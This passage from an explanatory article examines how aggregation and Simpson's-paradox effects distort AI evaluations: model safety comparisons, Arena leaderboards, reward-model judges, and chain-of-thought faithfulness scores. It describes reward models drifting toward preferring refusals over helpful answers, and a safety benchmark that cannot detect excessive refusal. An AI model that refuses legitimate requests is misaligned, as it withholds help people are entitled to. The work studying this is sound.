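For models A and B, this means finding out why A receives more adversarial requests. If A happens to be popular with security researchers, the type of customer is a common cause, and a fair comparison applies one mix to both models. Suppose the two have equal traffic, so that 30% of all requests are adversarial. Then

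A: 0.7 × 99 + 0.3 × 80 = 93.3%
B: 0.7 × 98 + 0.3 × 70 = 89.6%

But A's manner may itself raise the adversarial share, for example because its curt refusals provoke people into trying to get around them. A company that replaced B with A could then expect its safe rate to fall from 95.2% towards 89.5%.

Under Pearl's causal version of the "sure-thing principle", an action that makes an outcome more likely in every subpopulation also makes it more likely overall, provided that the action does not change the subpopulations' shares. The original principle, from decision theory, is that a person who would prefer one option whether or not some event occurred should also prefer it without knowing whether it occurred. In 1972, Blyth presented the reversal as a counterexample to that principle. Pearl's condition on the shares avoids this counterexample.

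Whether to pool groups also depends on the purpose of the comparison. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women, but researchers found no corresponding bias towards men in individual departments. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. The separate figures are the right ones for investigating discrimination, because the question is whether admissions staff treated women differently from men who applied to the same department. This holds even though gender plausibly influences the choice of department, and a simple rule against separating data by a consequence of the variable being studied would favour the pooled figures. An evaluator who asks how carefully a model treats a given request similarly needs separate figures for each kind of request, even if the model influences which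 requests it receives.

#### Objections to the causal view

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections to causal explanations of why these reversals surprise people. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues point out that reversals are surprising even where causation plays no part. If the large marbles in each of two bags are more often red than the small ones, most people would be surprised to find the opposite after both bags are poured into one box. In a survey of university students, only 12% recognised that the proportions in the separate groups do not determine the proportions in the combined group. Fitelson also prefers a non-causal explanation, in which people confuse two readings of a claim about evidence. One is that treatment raises the chance of recovery *among women*. The other is that being *a treated woman* raises it compared with everyone else.

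Both objections concern why the reversal looks paradoxical. Neither gives an evaluator a different rule for choosing between models, and Bandyopadhyay and colleagues deliberately offer no general rule. The causal view is hard to avoid in deployment decisions, because they depend on what will happen if someone changes the model.

Two other objections matter more in practice. Dong, Cai and Zhao argue that a small sample can show a reversal by chance, without a common cause. Spanos similarly argues that the frequencies in many textbook cases do not reflect the underlying probabilities. Spanos also treats a difference in group averages as a sign that the statistical model is wrong, which would seem to rule out real heterogeneity. An evaluator with only 20 adversarial requests for one of the models should seriously consider that a reversal may be due to chance. Geographical comparisons can also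 reverse when researchers change the size of the map units. Scale may be a proxy for a cause without being one itself. Topic categories for prompts could have the same problem, since nobody can say in advance how finely to divide them, and a further division might reverse the result again. Assigning requests to models at random, in fixed proportions, avoids most of this uncertainty.

### A claimed reversal in bias training

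Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) describe their results in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* as an instance of Simpson's paradox. They studied bias spillover, in which training a model to be less biased about one attribute changes its behaviour on others. They used BBQ, a benchmark of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about nine attributes such as age, religion and physical appearance. They trained three models on 3,847 of the gender questions with DPO, a training method based on preferred and rejected answers. They then measured how accuracy changed on the remaining gender questions and on all the other attributes.

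Half of the BBQ questions are ambiguous. In one question, parents choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model must say who is a good teacher. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. The other half are disambiguated by extra information. For example, if the text adds that the man has more experience and the woman has had many bad reviews, the correct answer is the man.

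Overall accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models. The researchers' main evidence of harm is that accuracy on the ambiguous questions about physical appearance fell in all three.

| Model | Ambiguous questions | Disambiguated questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% → 77.8% (−11.0) | 47.3% → 72.5% (+25.1) | 68.7% → 75.1% (+6.5) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% → 43.3% (−14.3) | 68.0% → 88.2% (+20.3) | 62.8% → 65.7% (+3.0) |
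| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% → 85.7% (−2.4) | 66.9% → 75.6% (+8.8) | 77.5% → 80.7% (+3.2) |

The rising average hides harm in one context, which is a partial form of cancellation and not a Simpson's reversal. In a reversal, results on both kinds of question would have moved in the opposite direction to the total, but here the results on disambiguated questions moved with it. The models also answered the same questions before and after training, split almost equally between the two kinds, so the proof above almost rules out a reversal.

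Some researchers use the term more loosely. *De-paradox Tree* (2026), which presents an algorithm for finding such patterns, includes cases where some subgroups follow the overall trend and others oppose it. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Using the same mix of subgroups on both sides of a comparison removes a true reversal. Here it cannot remove the harm, though the mix determines whether the harm shows up in the average. The average change on physical appearance would turn negative if ambiguous questions made up more than about 59% of the total for Llama, or about 78% for Qwen.

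The finding on physical appearance seems reliable for Llama and Qwen. For Mistral, the effect is probably smaller than reported, because Paraschou and colleagues counted only responses in the required format, and Mistral produced fewer of those before training. Counting the excluded responses as wrong reduces Mistral's drop in accuracy on ambiguous questions from 11.0 to 7.6 points.

The evidence for other attributes is weaker. Llama's accuracy on ambiguous questions also fell by 5.6 points for sexual orientation and 4.0 for disability. Qwen's reported fall of 2.1 points for sexual orientation seems to be a copying error, since the overall and disambiguated figures imply a fall of about 0.2 points, or one question in 432. The same table contains an impossible p-value of 1.611.

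It is also unclear how much of the harm is bias. A model that simply became more likely to name a person would do worse on ambiguous questions and better on disambiguated ones, which is the pattern for physical appearance. Accuracy alone does not distinguish wrong answers that follow a stereotype from those that go against it.

### Leaderboards built from human votes

The best-known rankings of language models come from prompts that users choose themselves. On the website Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a visitor enters a prompt, sees responses from two models side by side and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength θᵢ and assumes that

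P(j beats i) = e^θⱼ / (e^θⱼ + e^θᵢ)

The chance of winning depends only on the difference in strength. A difference of 0 means each wins half the time, and a difference of 1.1 means the stronger one wins about 75% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed votes most probable.

If every pair of models is compared equally often and on the same mix of prompts, the proof about fixed benchmarks also applies, and a model that is stronger on every prompt ranks higher overall. Random pairing helps meet these conditions, but models that join at different times may still be tested on different prompts, so reversals remain possible in principle.

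A more common problem is that no model is strongest on every prompt, so the overall ranking depends on what visitors ask. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 votes on 53 models, cast between April and July 2025, into 53 topic categories. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software. A category's rank correlation with the overall ranking was above 0.93 for topics such as home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. The model minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it had 138 wins and 30 losses.

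#### A ranking for each prompt

Separate rankings by topic need many votes. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SQL, which accounts for 0.6% of prompts on the site. A stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts, which would require collecting around a million votes in total.

Their alternative makes each strength a function of the prompt z:

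P(j beats i on prompt z) = e^θⱼ(z) / (e^θⱼ(z) + e^θᵢ(z))

A small language model, with its output layer replaced by one that produces a strength for each of 130 AI models, was trained on up to 1.5 million votes to predict which of two models would win from the prompt alone. Because it learns from all topics together, it can rank the models even for a new prompt.

Averaging models' strengths over a set of prompts is not a valid way to rank them on the whole set. If one model beats another 90% of the time on half of the prompts and 50% on the rest, the differences in strength are 2.2 and 0. Their average, 1.1, implies a win rate of 75%, but the true rate is 70%. This is the same behaviour seen with odds ratios, since differences in strength are logarithms of odds. Frick and colleagues instead compute the expected win rates over the set of prompts and fit a new Bradley–Terry model to those.

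The method predicted preferences much better than the ordinary leaderboard on 41,507 votes kept out of training. Its improvement over the leaderboard was several times the leaderboard's improvement over guessing. The researchers also built a router, which sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted strength. In January 2025, their best router scored 1389 on Chatbot Arena, 25 points more than the best single model available to it.

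The router's gain is good evidence that the order of the models changes between prompts, because a router could not have gained anything if one model had been the best choice for every prompt. The gain is modest, since 25 points on the Arena's scale correspond to winning about 54% of direct comparisons. The largest router was not the best, which the researchers attributed to statistical variation.

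#### How certain the differences are

Ranking models separately for every prompt creates many more chances to mistake noise for a difference. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, address this by calculating a range of plausible ranks for each model. They use a simpler form of θᵢ(z), in which a model's strength is a constant plus an effect for each of ten tags that may apply to the prompt, such as code or creativity. For each pair of models, they compute a confidence interval for the difference in strength, wide enough to allow for making all the comparisons at once. If the interval excludes zero, one model counts as clearly stronger than the other. A model's best plausible rank is one more than the number of clearly stronger models, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number of clearly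 weaker ones.

They applied the method to ten models from the collection of votes that Jung and colleagues used. The table shows each model's estimated rank on prompts with a single tag, followed by the 95% range.

| Model | Code | Creativity | Mathematics | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (1–7) | 3 (2–9) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 4 (2–9) | 1 (1–7) | 10 (6–10) |
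| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–2) | 2 (1–7) | 1 (1–1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 (1–8) | 7 (2–9) | 4 (1–7) | 5 (2–9) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 10 (10–10) | 9 (7–10) | 8 (2–10) |

Many of the apparent differences are too uncertain to act on. In mathematics, the four highest-ranked models in the table could each be anywhere from first to seventh. But some changes of order do survive. Qwen-Max is between first and fourth on code and between sixth and tenth on prompts that make specific demands, and Grok-4 is clearly first on the latter. (Each range covers one model and one tag. Across all ten models and ten tags there are a hundred such ranges, of which about five could be wrong by chance.)

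The contrast is sharper for combinations of tags. Grok-4 ranks last on prompts with six tags typical of complex coding and first on creative prompts, with no uncertainty about either rank. This result depends on the method's assumption that the effect of a combination is the sum of the separate effects of its tags.

Avelar Menendez and colleagues also examined prompt length, using an older set of votes on five models. GPT-4-1106 was clearly first on prompts of up to about 240 tokens, but beyond 1,127 tokens every model could have had any rank. Vicuna-7b was clearly the weakest of the five on prompts under 88 tokens, yet its range of possible ranks already includes first place at 240 tokens. A lack of information explains this better than any real strength on longer prompts, so the wide ranges don't show that the models are equally good on long prompts.

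Rankings sometimes change little with the kind of input. *CompanionBench* (2026), a fixed benchmark for AI emotional companionship, compares 28 systems across 24 subgroups of simulated users and scenarios in two languages. Rank correlations between the subgroups and the overall ranking ranged from 0.823 to 0.996, with a median of 0.952. The harder subgroups were harder for nearly all the systems. Even at a correlation of 0.95, closely ranked systems can change places, so a developer choosing between the top two would need to compare them on the relevant subgroup.

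## Reward models and judges: ranking prompts or ranking responses

Developers also need to rank individual responses. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model or prompted judge scores each one, and the user sees the response with the highest score. Developers usually check whether the scores are good enough for this by correlating them with a trusted measure of quality, such as human ratings, over a large set of prompts and responses.

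A judge's scores can correlate with response quality for two reasons. Some prompts get better answers than others, perhaps because they are easier, and the judge may give high scores to every response to those prompts. The judge may also give higher scores to the better responses to the same prompt. A correlation over the whole dataset mixes these two effects, but best-of-n selection depends only on the second, because it compares responses to a single prompt.

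Suppose a judge scores two responses to each of two prompts:

| Response | Judge's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 9 | 8 |
| A2 | 8 | 9 |
| B1 | 3 | 2 |
| B2 | 2 | 3 |

The correlation between score and quality is 35/37, or 0.95, over all four responses, but −1 within each prompt. The judge correctly gives higher scores to the answers to prompt A, but it ranks the two responses to each prompt in the wrong order.

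Using this judge to choose the better response to each prompt would give A1 and B1, with an average quality of 5, which is worse than the 5.5 expected from choosing at random. But using it to keep the best two of the four responses would give A1 and A2, with an average quality of 8.5, the highest possible.

### Between-prompt and within-prompt agreement

The law of total covariance separates the two kinds of agreement. Let S be the judge's score, Q the true quality and X the prompt. Then

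Cov(S, Q) = Cov(E[S | X], E[Q | X]) + E[Cov(S, Q | X)]

Here E[S | X] is the average score of the responses to prompt X. The between-prompt part, Cov(E[S | X], E[Q | X]), is positive if prompts with better answers also tend to have higher average scores. The within-prompt part, E[Cov(S, Q | X)], is the covariance among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. In the example, these parts are 9 and −0.25, which add up to 8.75.

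Variances split in the same way. Let b be the share of the variance in scores that lies between prompts, and d the same share for quality. The pooled correlation is then

r = √(bd) × between-prompt correlation + √((1 − b)(1 − d)) × within-prompt correlation

In the example, b and d are both 97%, so the within-prompt correlation has a weight of less than 3%. If the judge had got both choices right instead of wrong, the pooled correlation would have risen only from 0.95 to 1.

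### Choosing the best of four responses

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured both kinds of agreement on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four responses of comparable quality, three from versions of Llama-3.3-70B and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored each response on its own, from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with the dataset's reference scores, which only approximate true quality.

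The pooled correlation was 0.47 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The within-prompt correlation therefore has a weight of about 0.22 in the formula above and contributes only about 0.06 of the 0.47. A judge that could not tell which response to a prompt was better could still have had a pooled correlation of about 0.41.

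To measure how useful the judge's choices are, Landesberg calculates the recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (judge's choices − random choices) / (best possible choices − random choices)

Each term is the average quality of the chosen responses. Suppose four responses have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Random choice gives 0.74 on average and the best choice gives 0.90. A judge that gives all four the same score leaves the choice to chance, so its recovery is 0%. A judge that picks the 0.70 response has a recovery of −27%, even though that response is the second best.

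GPT-5's recovery over the 5,000 prompts was 21.0% (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%). It picked the best of the four responses for 31.6% of the prompts, not much more often than random choice would.

GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two responses to the same prompt tied in 67% of comparisons. For 99% of the prompts, at least two responses tied for the top score, so the choice between them was random. When two scores differed, the better response had the higher score 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as half right lowers that figure to 55.2%.

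Landesberg also tested five judges on a sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The pooled correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge, but it ranked the five judges correctly by recovery. The within-prompt correlation did not place Claude Sonnet 4 above GPT-4.1-mini, even though Claude Sonnet 4 recovered more. With only five judges, this may be luck. Still, the table suggests that a pooled correlation is more misleading about how useful a judge is than about which judge to use, at least when all the judges score the same responses.

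Pooled correlation is also easy to raise without improving any decision. When Landesberg rescaled the judges' scores to match the reference scores more closely, without changing their order, the pooled correlation rose by about 23% on average, while recovery hardly changed. Landesberg also added a deliberately bad response to each prompt. This raised GPT-5's pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the four comparable responses apart.

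The gap between the two correlations is smaller when quality varies mostly within prompts. On 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, only 30% of the variance in correctness was between problems, and the correlations were 0.38 and 0.30. Recovery was still 30%, so a judge with a small gap can still be poor at choosing among answers to the same problem.

#### Comparing responses directly

Landesberg then asked GPT-5 to compare two responses directly instead of scoring each separately. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both recovery figures are somewhat too high because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad response. Where the separate scores had tied but the reference scores differed, the direct comparison was right about 78% of the time. GPT-5 could therefore tell many of these responses apart, but scoring them separately had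 hidden this.

Direct comparison did not help in a stricter test with four responses per prompt, where a judge has to compare six pairs and combine the results. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery on 100 prompts was 12.3% with direct comparisons and 26.2% with separate scores. For GPT-5, on 40 prompts, the figures were 68.6% and 79.8%. The difference is hard to interpret because these samples are small and GPT-5's 79.8% is nearly four times its recovery in the main experiment.

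Ties are probably only part of the problem. In another experiment, Landesberg averaged five scores for each response. This reduced the share of prompts with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

### Choosing responses across prompts

Best-of-n selection does not depend on between-prompt agreement, but other uses of reward models do. For example, developers filter training data by keeping the highest-scoring responses from a set that covers many prompts, which means comparing the scores of responses to different prompts.

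The usual training method does not teach a reward model to make such comparisons. It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference between two scores matters. Suppose someone adds an offset c(x), which depends only on the prompt x, to the score r(x, y) of every response y:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

Subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt x cancels the offset c(x), so c(x) affects neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy on any test made of such pairs.

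In the earlier example, a second judge might give A1 and A2 scores of 2 and 3, and B1 and B2 scores of 8 and 9. This judge ranks both pairs correctly, so its recovery is 100%. But keeping its two highest-scoring responses would select B1 and B2, which have an average quality of 2.5, the lowest possible average.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much prompt averages matter for real reward models. They used 378 prompts from the HelpSteer dataset, each with four responses that annotators had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They scored the responses with six reward models and kept the top 30% for each model, or 454 responses. They then repeated the selection after centring the scores, which meant subtracting from each score the model's average score on twelve separately generated responses to the same prompt. Centring doesn't change how a model ranks the responses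 to each prompt.

For all six reward models, the centred scores selected less helpful responses than the original scores did. Responses selected by the original scores had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection. Centring lowered these averages by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The worst-affected model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, lost about three quarters of its improvement over random selection. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 were used as judges, centring lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.10 and 0.22 points, respectively. On a different dataset, which tests whether responses follow precise instructions, centring lowered the pass rate of the responses selected by the six reward models by 6 to 11 percentage points.

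A training experiment also showed that the best model for ranking responses can be worse at filtering. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained several versions of a model with 1.7 billion parameters. One version learned both the rating differences between responses to the same prompt and each prompt's average rating. Another learned only the differences. This second version was slightly more accurate on pairs of responses to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%), but the set it selected had an average rating 0.12 points lower. To check whether the first version's advantage came from the averages themselves, the researchers trained another version on averages assigned to the wrong prompts. Its selection was also worse than the first version's, by 0.11 points.

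Whether centring does harm depends on what the data is for. The researchers counted a very helpful answer to an easy prompt as better data than a mediocre answer to a hard one, and selecting by the original scores gave them more responses from prompts with good answers. A developer who wants a model to improve on hard prompts might prefer a more even selection across prompts. The researchers also trained models on the data selected with and without centring and found no difference between the models. That test was not very informative, because neither model clearly improved on its starting point.

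Differences between prompts in a model's scores also do not always reflect quality. In HelpSteer2, a related dataset, the average human rating varied little more from prompt to prompt than it would by chance. Yet differences between prompts accounted for between 34% and 64% of the variance in the six models' scores.

### Matching the measure to the decision

The effect of the offset c(x) is a useful guide to which average suits which decision.

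| Decision | Can the offset change the result? | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best response to each prompt | No | Recovery and within-prompt correlation |
| Compare two models by their mean scores on the same prompts | No, it cancels | Agreement with quality on the difference between the models |
| Keep the highest-scoring responses from many prompts | Yes | Average quality of the responses kept |
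| Accept every response above a fixed score | Yes | Share of responses accepted, and their quality |

Fixed thresholds are especially sensitive to a change of dataset. For each model, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold that accepted 30% of responses on half of the HelpSteer prompts. For five of the six models, the same threshold accepted 26% to 35% on the other half but 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2. A developer who blocks responses below a fixed safety score could have the same problem when users start asking about different things.

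Landesberg argues that within-prompt agreement is the relevant measure when developers use a reward model to train another model, because the model in training learns from differences in reward between its possible responses to the same prompt. This is plausible, but Landesberg did not test it by training a model.

### Opposite errors in one accuracy figure

Most benchmarks measure how accurately a reward model ranks responses to the same prompt, so differences in average reward between prompts don't affect the result. But a model can still rank responses correctly for one kind of prompt and incorrectly for another.

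*RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, has 441 safety prompts. For 284 of them the right response is a refusal, and for the other 157 it is a helpful answer. A reward model that always prefers refusal scores

(284 × 100% + 157 × 0%) / 441 = 64%

This is well above the 50% expected from guessing, and the same as the score of a model that is right 64% of the time on both kinds of prompt. A model that always prefers to answer scores 36%. Neither model distinguishes between the two kinds of prompt, so the 28-point difference between them comes only from the mix of prompts. Averaging the two subsets with equal weight would give both models 50%.

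Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, report a less extreme, accidental case. They wanted to reduce a reward model's preference for long and heavily formatted responses, so they reweighted its training examples and retrained it. *RM-Bench* is well suited to testing this because it has each response in three styles, from short and plain to long and formatted. Comparing every style of the better response with every style of the worse one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

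The retraining did what it was meant to do. When the worse response had the more elaborate style, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. It fell from 87.6% to 73.6% when the better response had the more elaborate style, which the researchers had expected to some extent. Accuracy over the whole benchmark barely changed (66.9% before and 66.4% after). The safety prompts show a side effect:

| Comparison | Refusal is right | Answer is right |
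|---|---|---|
| Better response is more elaborate | 99.1% → 92.8% | 96.3% → 52.2% |
| Both have the same style | 98.6% → 99.4% | 92.2% → 75.4% |
| Worse response is more elaborate | 96.9% → 99.8% | 74.9% → 89.1% |

Helpful answers tend to be long and refusals short, so a model that has learned to penalize length may start to prefer refusals. Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to the roughly 2,100 training pairs, out of 74,508, in which the rejected response was a short refusal.

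Each level of averaging made this damage look smaller. Averaged over the three kinds of comparison, accuracy on the prompts that deserve an answer fell by about 16 points. The official scoring pools these prompts with the more numerous refusal prompts, which reduces the fall to about 6 points for safety as a whole. It then averages safety with chat, code and mathematics. Chat had improved by 4 points, and the overall score fell by only 0.4 points.

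#### How a newer benchmark reports its subsets

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a score for each of its six subsets beside their unweighted average. Its 1,865 prompts test factual accuracy, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In most subsets, the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

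The highest-scoring model averaged 84.1%, with 98.4% on keeping to the topic and 66.3% on instruction following. Weighting each prompt equally would have raised its average to about 88.7%, because the instruction-following subset is one of the smallest. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B and Claude Opus 4 both averaged 76.5%, so a developer choosing between them would need the separate figures. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 96.4% on safety and 74.1% on factual accuracy, while Claude Opus 4 scored 89.5% and 82.7%.

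Reporting a score for each subset does not reveal opposite errors within a subset. *RewardBench 2* reports safety as a single score over 450 prompts. According to Malik and colleagues, each item has one response that does not comply with the request and three that do. If the non-compliant response is always the correct one, as this design suggests, a model that always preferred refusal would get full marks, so the subset could not detect excessive refusal.

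### The average effect of length on reward

Researchers may study what affects a reward model's scores instead of measuring its accuracy. The simplest way to test whether length raises the reward is to compare the average rewards of long and short responses. But the long responses may answer different prompts, or may be better, so the averages can differ greatly even if length has no effect on the reward.

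Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, define the effect causally. Let Y(1) be a response with some attribute, such as being long, and Y(0) the same response without it. For a prompt X and a reward model R, the average effect of the attribute is

E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

Only one version of each response exists in the data, so Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o write the other. Its rewrites also changed things they were not supposed to, such as spelling mistakes. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each rewrite back, and compared the two rewritten versions. Since GPT-4o wrote both, these unintended changes should affect both and roughly cancel.

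They tested this by adding typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel. Starting with a vowel should have no effect on the reward. One such review had a reward of −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, the reward rose to −5.6, mainly because GPT-4o also corrected the errors. Comparing those two versions would make it seem that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. The second rewrite started with a vowel again and also had a reward of −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. The method relies on GPT-4o making the same kinds of unwanted change in both directions, and on those changes adding to the reward independently of the attribute.

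Reber and colleagues tested widely used reward models and found a much larger effect of length with the simple comparison than with the rewrites. They suggest that much of the reported preference for length may be an artefact of the simple comparison.

#### Why the effect can depend on the starting point

An average causal effect can still hide opposite effects, because it is a weighted average of the effect on responses that have the attribute and the effect on responses that lack it. Each effect is the reward with the attribute minus the reward without it. Reber and colleagues calculate the two separately and warn that they can differ substantially.

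This could happen with length. Suppose the long responses in a dataset mostly answer questions that need detail, so shortening them would lower the reward by 2 points. The effect of length on these responses is +2. The short responses mostly answer simple questions, so lengthening them would only add padding and lower the reward by 2 points. The effect of length on these is −2. If half of the responses are long, the average effect is zero, even though the reward model responds strongly to length in every case.

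A developer worried that training will make short answers longer should look at the effect on responses that are currently short. The effect on long responses is more relevant to whether training will discourage a model from shortening them.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that the direction of length bias also differs between reward models. They tested how often each model preferred a correct answer to a school mathematics problem over an incorrect one, first when the two were of similar length and then when the correct answer was wordy. An older model preferred the correct answer more often when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, preferred it less often when it was wordy. An average over these models would have made length bias look smaller than it was in most of them.

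For at least one of the newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a pooled correlation would have been misleading about the direction as well. Over the varied prompts of *RewardBench 2*, its rewards had a positive correlation of 0.27 with length. A developer who saw only this figure might add a penalty for long responses and make the bias against wordy correct answers worse. (The two results come from different datasets, so the model may really favour length on some kinds of prompt.)

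Fein and colleagues also tried to correct the bias by removing the signal for length from the models' internal activations. On 512 prompts with 64 responses each, the average absolute correlation between reward and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. This was better than an existing correction that relies on the pooled relationship between length and reward.

### Annotator groups and a single reward

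A reward model trained on human preferences also averages over the people who gave them. Suppose 60% of annotators firmly prefer response A to response B and 40% firmly prefer B. The Bradley–Terry model fits these votes with a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which is a weak preference for A that no annotator holds. Best-of-n selection would then choose A over B every time. If the annotators were evenly split, the difference would be zero, even though every annotator had a firm preference.

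In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) looked for differences between groups of annotators in PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets that include information about the annotators. They trained a small Llama model with DPO, which needs no separate reward model. For each held-out comparison, they calculated the preference margin, which is the trained model's log-probability for the preferred response minus that for the other response.

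The margins varied widely between annotators with different levels of education. In both datasets, groups with few comparisons tended to have lower margins than the average. Weighting every comparison equally gives these groups little influence, so the resulting average was higher than it would be if every group had equal weight. Weighting groups equally only partly corrects this, because it still combines all the groups into one number.

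Their alternative changes how training treats the strength of a preference. In ordinary DPO, the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

where Δ is the difference in reward and β, which sets how decisive people are, has the same value for every comparison. MixDPO treats β as varying from one comparison to the next and learns its distribution during training. This does not require any information about who the annotators are. Imai and colleagues report an improvement of 11.2 points in overall performance for Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. On PRISM, the average margin over groups also rose compared with DPO, while the average over comparisons stayed about the same.

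The evidence about individual groups is limited. Imai and colleagues used 425 test comparisons per dataset, so the smallest groups had very few. A larger margin also does not necessarily mean the model orders more pairs correctly, because doubling every margin would leave every order unchanged.

MixDPO also allows people to differ only in how strongly they prefer a response, not in which one. Both distributions the researchers tried for β contain only positive values, so if Δ is positive, P is above one half for every β. In the example with a 60–40 split, the method would treat two groups with firm, opposite views as a single population that slightly prefers A.

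## Scores computed only on selected inputs

A fixed benchmark protects a comparison from a Simpson's reversal only if every input counts for both systems. Many alignment metrics don't meet this condition because they average only over selected cases, such as questions the model answered correctly, questions where a hint changed its answer, or prompts it did not refuse. Which inputs are selected depends on the model, so two models tested on the same benchmark end up scored on different inputs.

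Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy and 50 hard questions. An evaluator wants to know how often a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer, but checks the reasoning only when the answer is correct. Assume that at each level of difficulty, the reasoning is faithful equally often for right and wrong answers.

| Model | Easy: correct | Easy: faithful | Hard: correct | Hard: faithful | Faithful, correct answers only | Faithful, all answers |
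|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 of 50 | 90% | 40 of 50 | 50% | 72.2% | 70% |
| B | 50 of 50 | 84% | 10 of 50 | 40% | 76.7% | 62% |

Model A's reasoning is more often faithful on both kinds of question, yet its filtered score is lower. It solved more of the hard questions, where its reasoning is less often faithful, so more of them stayed in its average.

### The size of the gap

In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) measured how much such a filter changes the result of a faithfulness test. They generated arithmetic problems in which later steps use the results of earlier ones, and asked models to solve them step by step. They also posed an edited version of each problem that fixed one intermediate value, for example by stating that step 3 equals 12. A model that really works through the steps should reach the answer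 that follows from the fixed value.

Let C be 1 if the model answered the original problem correctly and 0 otherwise. Let A be 1 if it gave the right answer to the edited version, which Pan and Pan call compliance. A program computed the right answer to every edited problem, so they could measure compliance even where the model had got the original wrong. For GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, the counts over 1,000 problems were:

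| Original problem | Complied | Did not comply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 299 | 216 | 515 |
| Wrong | 208 | 277 | 485 |
| All | 507 | 493 | 1,000 |

Compliance was 50.7% (507/1,000) over all problems and 58.1% (299/515) over those with a correct original answer. Scoring only the problems with a correct original answer raised the score by 7.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 10.4).

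The gap has an exact formula. The filtered average is E[AC]/E[C], and E[C] is simply P(C = 1), the share of inputs that pass the filter. Therefore

gap = E[AC]/P(C = 1) − E[A] = (E[AC] − E[A]E[C])/P(C = 1) = Cov(A, C)/P(C = 1)

For GLM-5.3 this is (0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515)/0.515 = 0.074. The formula needs no assumption about how the model works. The same gap can also be written as

gap = share of inputs excluded × (average among those kept − average among those excluded)

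which here is 0.485 × (58.1 − 42.9) = 7.4 points. This version is easier to use as a rough check. If a filter removes 3% of the inputs, it can't move a score between 0% and 100% by more than 3 points. A filter that removes half of them can do a lot.

The test is a fairly loose measure of faithfulness. The model received each edited version as a separate problem, so compliance is partly a second test of arithmetic. A model that follows its own reasoning but makes an arithmetic error counts as non-compliant, which alone would make A and C correlate.

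### Difficulty and collider bias

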